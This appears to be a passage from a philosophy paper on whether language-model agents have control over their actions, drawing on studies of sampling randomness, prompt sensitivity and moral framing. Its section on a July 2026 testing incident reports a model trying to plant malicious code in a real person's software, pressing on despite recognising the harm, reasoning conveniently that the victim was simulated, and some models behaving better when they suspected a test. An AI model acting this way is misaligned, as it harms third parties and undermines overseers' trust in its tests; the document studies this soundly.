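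But the argument from randomness depends on the stronger claim that randomness rules out agency, and Keshet does not argue for that. Keshet holds that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism as such. If an operator removed the random draw by switching to greedy decoding, Keshet would still deny that the system is an agent, because it would still lack intrinsic intentionality. The random draw therefore cannot be the reason for denying it agency.

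In reply to people who think an action can be both caused and free, Keshet accepts that this is possible if the mechanism responds to reasons, but asserts that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". This assumes that a process governed by statistical correlations cannot also respond to reasons. A model that learned from statistical regularities might still hold payments when the evidence points to fraud and release them when it does not, and only testing can show whether a model does this.

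Keshet also considers systems that generate several candidate answers and choose the most frequent, and denies that this amounts to endorsing an answer. Suppose the unreliable accounts agent drew 101 commands from the same notes and the software followed the majority. It would hold the invoice about 98% of the time instead of 60%. Keshet could fairly say that the agent understands the invoice no better than before. But if the model and the voting software together count as the agent, its actions follow its judgement much more closely, which improves its control. Voting would not help an agent that was more likely to issue the wrong command, because it makes the system even more likely to follow whichever command is already more likely.

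### Determinism at one level and not at another

List thinks that free will requires alternative possibilities, but denies that a system needs random or unpredictable algorithms to have them. Whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which one describes it. On this view, a language-model agent would not need sampling to have real alternatives.

The lowest-level description of the accounts agent covers every binary operation in the hardware, including the state of the random-number generator. The agent-level description includes only the agent's beliefs, desires and options, so a great many low-level states fit it. In two such states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, the agent has the same instructions and has reached the same verdict, but the generator is at a different point in its sequence. From *s*₁ the machine can only go on to "hold", and from *s*₂ only to "release". Both commands are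 therefore possible given only the agent-level description, even though each history is fixed at the lower level.

Greedy decoding does not necessarily remove this openness. Two runs might express the same judgement in slightly different words, and the wording could change which command the agent picks when the choice is close. Choosing the same way every time does not remove the agent's options either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and each order is still a choice even though his friends can predict it. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List takes this to mean that Luther could not have done otherwise without abandoning his values. In the same sense, an accounts agent that held the payment in all 1,000 replays could have released it.

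So neither determinism in the hardware nor randomness in the software shows whether an agent has choices. A tossed coin can also land either way at the level at which people usually describe it, but nobody thinks it chooses. List's view does not answer the luck objection, however. The repaired rollback case fixes the agent-level state and lets the lower-level state vary, so the same openness that gives the agent alternatives also allows it to act against its judgement. This is one reason List treats having options as a separate condition from control, which requires the agent to take an option because of what it thinks.

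### Leaving a choice to chance on purpose

Sometimes the best policy is to randomise. Suppose the accounts agent decides to send 5% of ordinary-looking invoices for a manual check, and picks them at random so that fraudsters cannot learn which ones avoid a check. Someone who submits twenty false invoices has about a 64% chance of having at least one checked. If an honest supplier complains about a delay, the agent can explain why it picks invoices at random, although there is no reason why it picked that supplier's invoice over another. The agent chose the odds and can justify them, whereas the agent that releases 400 payments in 1,000 against its own judgement did not choose that rate.

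Mele suggests that people can be partly responsible for the odds of their own lapses, because their past choices helped form the character that produces those lapses. A language-model agent mostly cannot shape its odds this way, because it does not change its weights in ordinary use and usually does not set its own temperature. It still has some control within a run. For example, it could adopt the rule that no payment goes to a new bank account until a colleague has telephoned the supplier. If the software enforced that rule, a stray "release" would do no harm.

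An agent can be responsible for a lottery only if it can run one, and models are bad at this when they rely on their own sampling. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 tasks that asked for a random result, such as a draw from a named distribution, the output of a program that uses random numbers, or a shuffled list. It gave each task to a model 100 times in separate calls and compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. A model passed a task if a standard statistical test, set to a lenient threshold, found no significant difference between the two. An ordinary random-number generator passes every task. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.64%, GPT-5.4 passed 15.18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.70%. These are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

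The failures are hard to see in a few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.76% of the tasks when it gave only two answers per task. Abaskohi and colleagues let four models reason before answering, which raised the pass rate over 100 answers by at most about 3.5 percentage points. Raising the temperature helped more, but it could not fix every failure because the models' probabilities were often wrong. On two of the tasks, a small Llama model's answers closely followed its computed probabilities, but those probabilities did not match the distribution it had to reproduce.

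An accounts agent that tried to pick invoices at random without a tool might therefore check far fewer than one in twenty, or keep picking the same kind of supplier, while describing the checks as random in its notes. The supplier who complained would then get a false explanation. Abaskohi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that frontier models can convert random numbers supplied to them into draws from a requested distribution, even though they are poor at sampling from one directly. The agent could therefore avoid the problem by asking a separate tool for a number between 0 and 1 and checking the invoice if the number is below 0.05. A colleague could then audit the draw, and the agent would be accountable for choosing this method and for following the result.

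## How far small changes of prompt shift behaviour

An accounts agent that always issues the same command from the same prompt may issue a different one when someone edits the prompt. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists randomness and sensitivity to wording as separate defects of language-model agents. Experimenters can easily confuse the two, because an agent that changes its command after an edit might have changed it anyway. Researchers have tried changing the formatting, the wording or order of the options, the way the prompt frames the same facts, and the irrelevant context around the task.

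### Separating wording from noise

If a researcher runs the accounts agent once under each of two wordings, it may hold the invoice in one run and release it in the other purely by chance. An agent with a 5% chance of releasing the money under either wording will give different results in 9.5% of such pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The unreliable agent, which holds the invoice 60% of the time, will do so in 48% of pairs. A study that tried each wording once and counted reversals would report those figures as prompt sensitivity even if the wording had no effect.

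The remedy is to run each wording of the prompt many times. In this invented example, two agents each read the same invoice 100 times with each of four wordings.

| Agent | Holds under wordings 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Standard deviation between wordings | Standard deviation expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96, 93, 95, 96 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 99, 97, 80, 96 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

If an agent holds with probability *p*, its share of holds over *n* runs will vary by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) through chance alone. The last column averages this over the four wordings. Agent A's results differ by less than we would expect from chance, so they are no evidence that wording matters. Agent B's results differ by far more than chance would explain. If we square its two figures, subtract the second from the first and take the square root, we get a little over 8 points of variation that sampling cannot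 explain, nearly all of it due to wording 3.

Greedy decoding removes the random draws but can still mislead about the size of an edit's effect. An edit that lowers the chance of a hold from 51% to 49% reverses the choice, while a much larger drop, from 99% to 60%, leaves it unchanged.

### Formatting, and the reply about scoring

The best-known early measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the prompt's formatting, such as its spacing, separators, capital letters and numbering style. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, using models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with a Llama 2 model, was 76.

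Those models are several generations old, and the scoring method may have exaggerated the effect. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability. That can misrepresent a model that was about to write "The correct option is B", because it gives the bare letter B a low probability as the next token.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring of this kind and from rigid text matching. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers both by the older methods and by having another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across templates was 28 points under the older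 scoring and 0.5 points under the newer. Human checkers largely agreed with the judging model.

The reply is a good answer to claims about average accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same. In the sample that people checked, only 73% of questions were answered all right or all wrong across the 12 templates, and the figure was 52% on a set of very hard science questions. A model can keep the same average while getting different questions right. This matters for the accounts agent because the company using it cares which invoices it pays.

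Rigid software can also make a working agent fail. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a program that matched requests against a list of steps and reported to the agent which steps were already done. When the researchers reworded the requests, the program reported unfinished steps as finished, and the agent skipped them. An agent that read the raw record instead of the program's reports interpreted the same rewordings correctly.

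### Paraphrase and the order of options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested whether relabelling the options changes a model's moral choices. They gave a small Llama 2 model 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. When the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model's valid answers split 53% to 47%. When the same options, in the same order, were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences about whom to save almost entirely reversed, but because it chose (B) almost regardless of who would die, those answers don't show a preference between the victims.

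Paraphrasing seems to matter more than formatting in newer tests. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave agents built on ten models about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. For edits of matched severity, paraphrases and synonyms changed answers more often than reordering, new formatting and distracting text. The gap was 19.7 percentage points, or 11.1 without the Qwen models. Some of this gap may be harmless, since a synonym can slightly change a question's meaning.

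### Framing the same facts

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a useful job despite hating it.

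Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so omission bias is not a clear case of sensitivity to something irrelevant. The second bias that Cheung and colleagues found is harder to defend. They asked about the same choice in opposite ways, as in "Do you leave the meeting to help your roommate?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Most of the models leaned towards "no" for both wordings, although answering "no" to both is inconsistent. In a study with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

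*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar tendency in other models. In English, replacing the neutral answers A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

A model's yes-or-no answer can depend on its judgement of the action, a bias towards one word, and which word comes first in the prompt. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these influences with about 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, listed the answers in both orders, and sometimes used neutral labels. On Huang's scale, 0 means that switching between "approve" and "oppose" did not change the model's position, and −1 means that the model always answered "no".

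Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, though on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned. Its preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70 and its preference for whichever word came last −0.21. When the prompt listed "no" first, the two preferences partly cancelled out and the score was −0.49. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08 and looked robust. But when the answers were A and B, it leaned strongly towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed (0.42 on the same scale), so it tended to approve when Huang asked if it approved and to oppose when Huang asked if it opposed.

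Huang also had the models rate the options on number scales and state decisions in their own words. The ratings changed little with the prompt's wording, and the free-text decisions agreed closely with the ratings. Many of these models seem to have a fairly stable leaning that a forced yes-or-no answer distorts. The accounts agent writes its notes in free text but must choose its command from a short list, so a similar distortion could make its command differ from its judgement.

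Framing had most effect where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a simple formula for the chance of choosing an option under two opposite framings:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the option, from −1 to 1, *m* is how strongly the framing pushes the model towards or away from it, and *s* is small if the model answers decisively. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses the option 73% of the time under one framing and 27% under the other. A model that strongly favours the option (θ = 0.8) chooses it 99% and 95% of the time. Because the same push has less effect on a strong preference, a test made up of choices where the model has one can make a sensitive model look robust.

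Some apparent framing effects arise because the prompts ask different questions. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" on 14% of 100 runs, and on 99% when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. A careful person might also answer these differently, since not everything permissible is advisable. But "yes" answers also rose from 14% to 100% when Himmelreich kept the first question and described the case instead of only naming it. Most answers to the original prompt were refusals or evasions, and only 17% were a clear "no".

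Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to one unchanged prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, which is more than sampling could plausibly explain. The model version was the same, and Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. A researcher who tests one wording this week and another next week could mistake such a change for an effect of wording.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on everyday disputes. The models judged 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, as well as edited versions of those posts. The last two rows of the table come from a smaller test with 100 unedited posts.

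| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location or one extra sentence | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

Three runs on the same unedited post disagreed in 8.3% of cases, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of the small edits as largely noise. That comparison overstates how many changed verdicts noise would explain. If a model gives an unusual verdict 3% of the time, three runs will disagree about 9% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only about 3% of the time. The small edits therefore probably had some effect. This is clearest for GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts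 after the edits, although its repeated runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases.

The larger effects are well above the noise, but not all of them come from irrelevant changes. A remark that the other person has "done this kind of thing before" is evidence about who was at fault. The point-of-view edits also removed the forum's slang and asked about fault in different words. But moving identical instructions to the system prompt gives no reason for a different verdict on a quarrel. In one case, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, the opposite of the edit's intended effect.

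### Irrelevant context

Psychologists have reported that people help others more readily near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less readily near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in GPT-4.1 and three small models. They put a short, unrelated story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral choice. They read the probabilities of the two actions directly from the model, so random draws could not affect the results. In difficult dilemmas, these probabilities shifted by an average of about 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of story.

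Unpleasant stories also shifted choices even when one action was plainly better, reducing a small Llama model's probability of choosing that action by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of that drop had little to do with the unpleasantness, because in every model the probability was at most 9 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. Adding any text seems to have been enough to shift the Llama model's choices. Effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effects, and it made two of the small models more sensitive.

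### Agents that act through tools

Most of these experiments collected only a verdict. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent can carry a misreading of its instructions through all its later actions. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with failed tools and malformed replies, but that their robustness to paraphrased instructions varied widely. The damage from a misreading depends partly on what the agent is free to do. In simulated customer service, a misread instruction could lead only to a narrow range of valid tool calls, whereas in open research tasks it could lead to a completely different search.

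In a pilot with 80 runs, *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents whose prompts left them to decide what to do, using ten runs for each wording. In one scenario, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs. The share fell to zero under one rewording with the same meaning and rose to 100% under another. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the true rate were 60%, the chance of seeing no such statement in ten runs would be about 1 in 10,000. One model probed the boundaries of its environment on about three turns per run under the original prompts and almost never under the new wording. These agents had little reason to prefer one course to another, so their sensitivity may be a poor guide to that of an agent with clear instructions.

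Context unrelated to the task can also affect what agents do, including how they search and which sources they collect. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that susceptibility to irrelevant persuasion varies with the model and the persona it adopts.

An agent should respond to some changes of wording, such as those that add an instruction. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes how the model Fable, faced with an impossible programming task, usually referred the problem to a human and then stopped. When the prompt told it to stop if the tests were logically flawed, it more often stopped directly.

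### Scale, reasoning and training

Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to small changes of prompt. Sclar and colleagues found large formatting effects even in the biggest Llama 2 model. Shaw and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger models to resist distraction, with exceptions. In Huang's tests, which included models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, neither size nor release date predicted how strongly the form of the question affected a model.

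Reasoning before answering reduces some prompt effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no score 0.70 closer to zero, and at maximum effort Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind that Huang measured. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly removed the effect of printed order but left the preference for one answer word in place. Four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Results for a model labelled as "reasoning" can also be misleading, because at low effort Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of Huang's calls.

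Training can create a bias as well as reduce one. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without chatbot training did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

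## Reasons-responsiveness: which shifts of behaviour count against control

According to the argument from sensitivity, it counts against an agent's control that a change of prompt can reverse its choice. But the prompt is also the agent's only source of information about the case. If the accounts agent reads that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details by telephone, it should switch from "hold" to "release". An agent that ignored its prompt would treat every invoice alike. An account from the free-will literature helps to separate the changes of behaviour that are part of control from those that count against it.

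### Guidance control

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires "guidance control". An agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as deliberation or habit. In the accounts agent, the obvious candidate is the weights together with the software that samples tokens and runs the loop, with the prompt as input.

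An agent can have guidance control over an action even if it could not have done otherwise on that occasion. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that other possible situations matter only because they help specify the dispositions of the process that actually operated. A glass is fragile because of what would happen if somebody dropped it, even if nobody ever does. So rerunning an agent with altered prompts is a fair way to test for this kind of control.

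Receptivity, one of the two parts of responsiveness, is the capacity to recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require it to be regular, so the cases in which the agent recognises a reason must form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the buyer would recognise $5 million as too much to pay but not $6 million, something is wrong with the process behind the purchase, and we should not hold the buyer responsible for buying the ticket.

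Reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices. Fischer and Ravizza require much less here than for recognising reasons. They require only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. They think one is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. The agent must recognise some moral reasons but need not react to them.

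Many philosophers find this standard too lenient. Alfred Mele's counterexample is Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years, although he would run out if the house were on fire. Under the original standard, Fred is responsible for staying in on an ordinary day. Fischer replies that he could strengthen the condition by adding "spheres of responsiveness", so that responding only to extreme reasons would not be enough. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza do. An accounts agent that stopped a payment only when the invoice was explicitly labelled fraudulent would be like Fred, and we would not say that it controlled its payments in light of the evidence.

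The remaining requirement is ownership, which agents acquire by taking responsibility for a mechanism. To do this, they must see their choices as having effects in the world, accept that they are fair targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base both views on evidence. Fischer later said he was willing to drop the second condition. A language-model agent can easily write sentences that express all three, but Keshet would deny that it means any of them. List and Pettit's control condition does not require ownership, so the argument from sensitivity depends on responsiveness.

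### Two ways to fail

Suppose the accounts agent has held the suspicious invoice, and we run it again with one change to its prompt.

| | A reason changes: the supplier confirms the new bank details by telephone | Only an irrelevant cue changes: the commands are labelled A and B instead of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent now releases the payment** | Responsive: it pays a genuine invoice | Capricious: it pays a thief because of a label |
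| **The agent still holds the payment** | Unresponsive: it ignores good evidence | Stable: it keeps the money from the thief |

The top right and bottom left cells are failures. The argument from sensitivity covers only the first. The stuck agent described earlier, which holds every invoice whatever it has concluded, would get full marks on a test that used only the right-hand column. Control requires behaviour to change often in the left-hand column and rarely in the right.

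Sorting real cases into the table takes some care. A new reason should change the command only if it outweighs the reasons for the current one, so an agent has not failed if it still holds the invoice after reading that the supplier has a new logo. Some cues that look irrelevant are evidence. The word "urgent" in the subject line has no direct bearing on whether an invoice is genuine, but it can be evidence of fraud because fraudsters like to hurry people. Because the agent's outputs are sampled, each cell also has to hold a rate over many runs.

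### An attempt to measure responsiveness

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, scores agents on both columns at once. Each trial gave a model a short event and asked it to pick one of six action codes, among them option A, option B, a veto, and deferring the decision. Jia then changed either the information that should decide the action, such as a reason or a remembered commitment, or only an irrelevant cue. Jia fixed the correct answer in advance and kept it out of the prompt. In simplified form, the score is:

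$$B = P(\text{correct action} \mid \text{decisive information changed}) - P(\text{action changed} \mid \text{only a cue changed})$$

An accounts agent that followed 95% of relevant changes and 5% of irrelevant ones would score 0.90. The stuck agent would score 0, because nothing moves it. An agent that tossed a coin between "hold" and "release" would also score 0, since it would match the right command half the time and depart from its earlier command half the time. The score therefore distinguishes control from mere variability and mere steadiness, but it doesn't show whether an agent loses points by missing relevant changes or by following irrelevant ones. An agent that followed every relevant change and 30% of irrelevant ones would score 0.70, as would one that followed 70% of relevant changes and no irrelevant ones.

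The first experiment covered 57,816 trials across seven collections of text. In all seven, an agent with explicit records of its reasons, memories and vetoes outscored a high-temperature agent without them. As Jia points out, the first agent also had more information, so this comparison is weak evidence. Later experiments with four small open models (three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Mistral) used better controls. Accuracy with the full information was on average 55 percentage points higher than when Jia removed those records, 59 points higher than when Jia drew actions at random in the model's usual proportions, and nearly 90 points higher than when the prompt contained the decisive information from some other event. In a stricter test, removing everything that carried the decisive information cut the largest model's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. A milder deletion lowered the four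 models' average accuracy by only about 4 points, which Jia attributes to the way the deletion was done.

So the models' actions did depend on the relevant information, and something like the left-hand column can be measured. But a model can follow information without judging whether it applies. When Jia gave two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max, only the decisive text, both chose the right action every time, but the text contained the code of the correct action, so they could have succeeded by copying it. The models also followed text that had no bearing on the case. When given the decisive text from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-max 53%. An accounts agent that behaved like this would release a payment because of a note about somebody else's invoice. Jia reduced both figures to 3% with a simple program that checked whether the text belonged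 to the current event, so the system behaved better although the model's judgement had not improved.

Jia found that adding a score of this kind to other predictors, such as a model's confidence and the consistency of its answers, improved forecasts of which attempts at a practical task would succeed. Six models read 300 reports of faults in open-source software and had to name the files that needed changing. With the score, the forecast ranked a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 93.5% of the time, up from 87.3% without it. The models did not have to repair the faults, and no moral reasons were relevant to their choices.

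### Replays of the July 2026 incident

A safety test that went wrong gives evidence about whether a model responds to moral reasons. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

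Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulator with no internet connection. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited that summary just before a harmful step. They added clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

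Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. A true rate much below 89% would be unlikely to produce this result. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

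This is the bottom left cell of the table. A decisive reason appeared in the prompt and the model's behaviour stayed the same, which is the opposite of the failure described in the argument from sensitivity. The effect of the explicit instruction also counts against the claim that an agent able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any other. The model stopped in 22 runs out of 25 when told to, but in none when given only the facts that would justify telling it to. By Fischer and Ravizza's original standard, those 22 runs might be enough to show that it could have reacted to the facts as well. But the model looks more like Fred, who can leave the house for one sort of reason and not for another.

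The edited summary still listed the harmful step among the things to do next, so it was not entirely one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that limits on a task would normally come from the system prompt or the user. A person who found such contradictory notes in their own handwriting might be confused for a while, but they would probably stop to find out which part was true, at least if a stranger could be harmed.

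#### Judgement or control?

If Mythos 5 judged that it was about to harm someone and went ahead, it lacked control or failed to use it. If it judged that the maintainer was simulated, it acted on a mistaken judgement. Its answers to the direct questions do not settle which of these happened, because it gave them in separate copies of the run. The copy that acted had not written, immediately before acting, that a real person would suffer.

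The models' written reasoning gives mixed evidence. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which the attack continued contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, harm never came up, which suggests that the model failed to form any judgement about it. When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, it often concluded that he or she was part of the simulation, which appears to be a mistake of judgement.

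But the mistakes were suspiciously convenient for Mythos 5. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a staged character, although many human programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely to reach that conclusion the longer its attack went on. But when another model assessed what Mythos 5 had learned during the runs, it found that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

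The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a task continue. If they are right, the choice shaped the judgement, which reverses the order that List and Pettit's condition requires. That would be a failure of control even though the action and the stated judgement agreed. The evidence is indirect, since it depends on what the model wrote about itself. A more direct test would be to ask the question in the middle of a run, leave the model's answer in its prompt, and let it continue. If it wrote that it was about to harm a real person and then did so, we could no longer explain the harm as a mistake about the facts.

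Anthropic, assessing separate but similar incidents, describes both a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real and recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. The law treats human recklessness as a fault because the reckless person could have paid attention to the risk. The replays cast doubt on whether Mythos 5 could have done so in the middle of its task.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. However, when the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The measured gap therefore depends on how the question is worded.

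Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to carry out the final harmful step in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in at most 1%. A low rate can have different explanations. When Opus 5 stopped, its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 never took the final step, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it may have been responding to non-moral reasons. Several of the best-behaved models also suspected that their conduct was being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently elsewhere.

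### Whether people would pass

If irrelevant influences rule out control, they may rule it out for people too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the description mentioned lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option, compared with 22% when it mentioned deaths. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment across many laboratories in 2014 and found an effect roughly half as large. Expertise seems to give little protection. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order and wording of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers about as much as other academics.

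The choices that framing shifts are mostly close calls. In the disease problem, for example, the two responses save the same number of people on average. Framing also seems to change which option people judge best, and they then choose that option. So framing effects are more of a problem for List and Pettit's second condition than for their third. They still count somewhat against people's control, but models did worse than people in at least one direct comparison, in which Cheung and colleagues tested opposite yes-or-no wordings.

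Social psychologists have reported larger effects on what people actually do. Philosophers call this work situationist because it emphasises situations over character. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up some dropped papers, compared with one of 25 who had found nothing. John Doris and Gilbert Harman, among others, concluded that traits such as kindness explain much less of people's behaviour than we suppose.

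The replication record is uneven. Two attempts to repeat the dime experiment in the 1970s did not find the effect. The seminary study had only about ten students in its most hurried group, and being late gave them some reason to keep going, since somebody was waiting for the talk. Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience have held up better. In his best-known version, from 1963, 26 of 40 people obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, up to the highest setting. Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure and reported in 2009 that 70% were ready to go on past the point where the victim first demanded to stop, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable experiment.

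The more trivial the influence, the weaker the evidence that it has a large effect on people. Milgram's result is a failure to respond to a strong reason (the victim's protests) under pressure to finish a task, and it resembles the AISI replays much more than it resembles a change of labels. It differs from the replays in one important way: many of Milgram's volunteers argued with the experimenter, sweated and trembled, so they recognised the reason even when they did not act on it.

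Dana Nelkin, who thinks that responsibility depends on responding to reasons, argued in 2005 that experiments like Darley and Batson's are disturbing mainly because they make us wonder whether people regularly act with the capacity to recognise good reasons and act on them. She thought this mattered more than what the experiments imply about character. That is the right worry, but the experiments give it only limited support. Darley and Batson tested each student once, so their results show how many people in each group helped, but not that any particular student who walked past was unable to stop.

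Manuel Vargas conceded more in 2013, when he argued that we should stop thinking of control as a single power that stays the same across situations. Someone may be good at responding to a colleague's distress in private and bad at it in a crowd, and be more or less responsible accordingly. On this view, the experiments help to identify situations in which control is weak, and people can arrange their surroundings to encounter those situations less often.

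Vargas's proposal suits language-model agents well. It conflicts with the claim that an agent able to react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason, and the AISI replays favour Vargas's view. An agent's responses to reasons are also easier to map than a person's, because experimenters can replay the agent's choices.

### How much failure control can survive

People and agents both fail sometimes, so the sensitivity argument needs a standard for how much failure is too much. Suppose three accounts agents each read fraudulent and genuine invoices many times, with both the usual labels and new ones. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent holds the payment.

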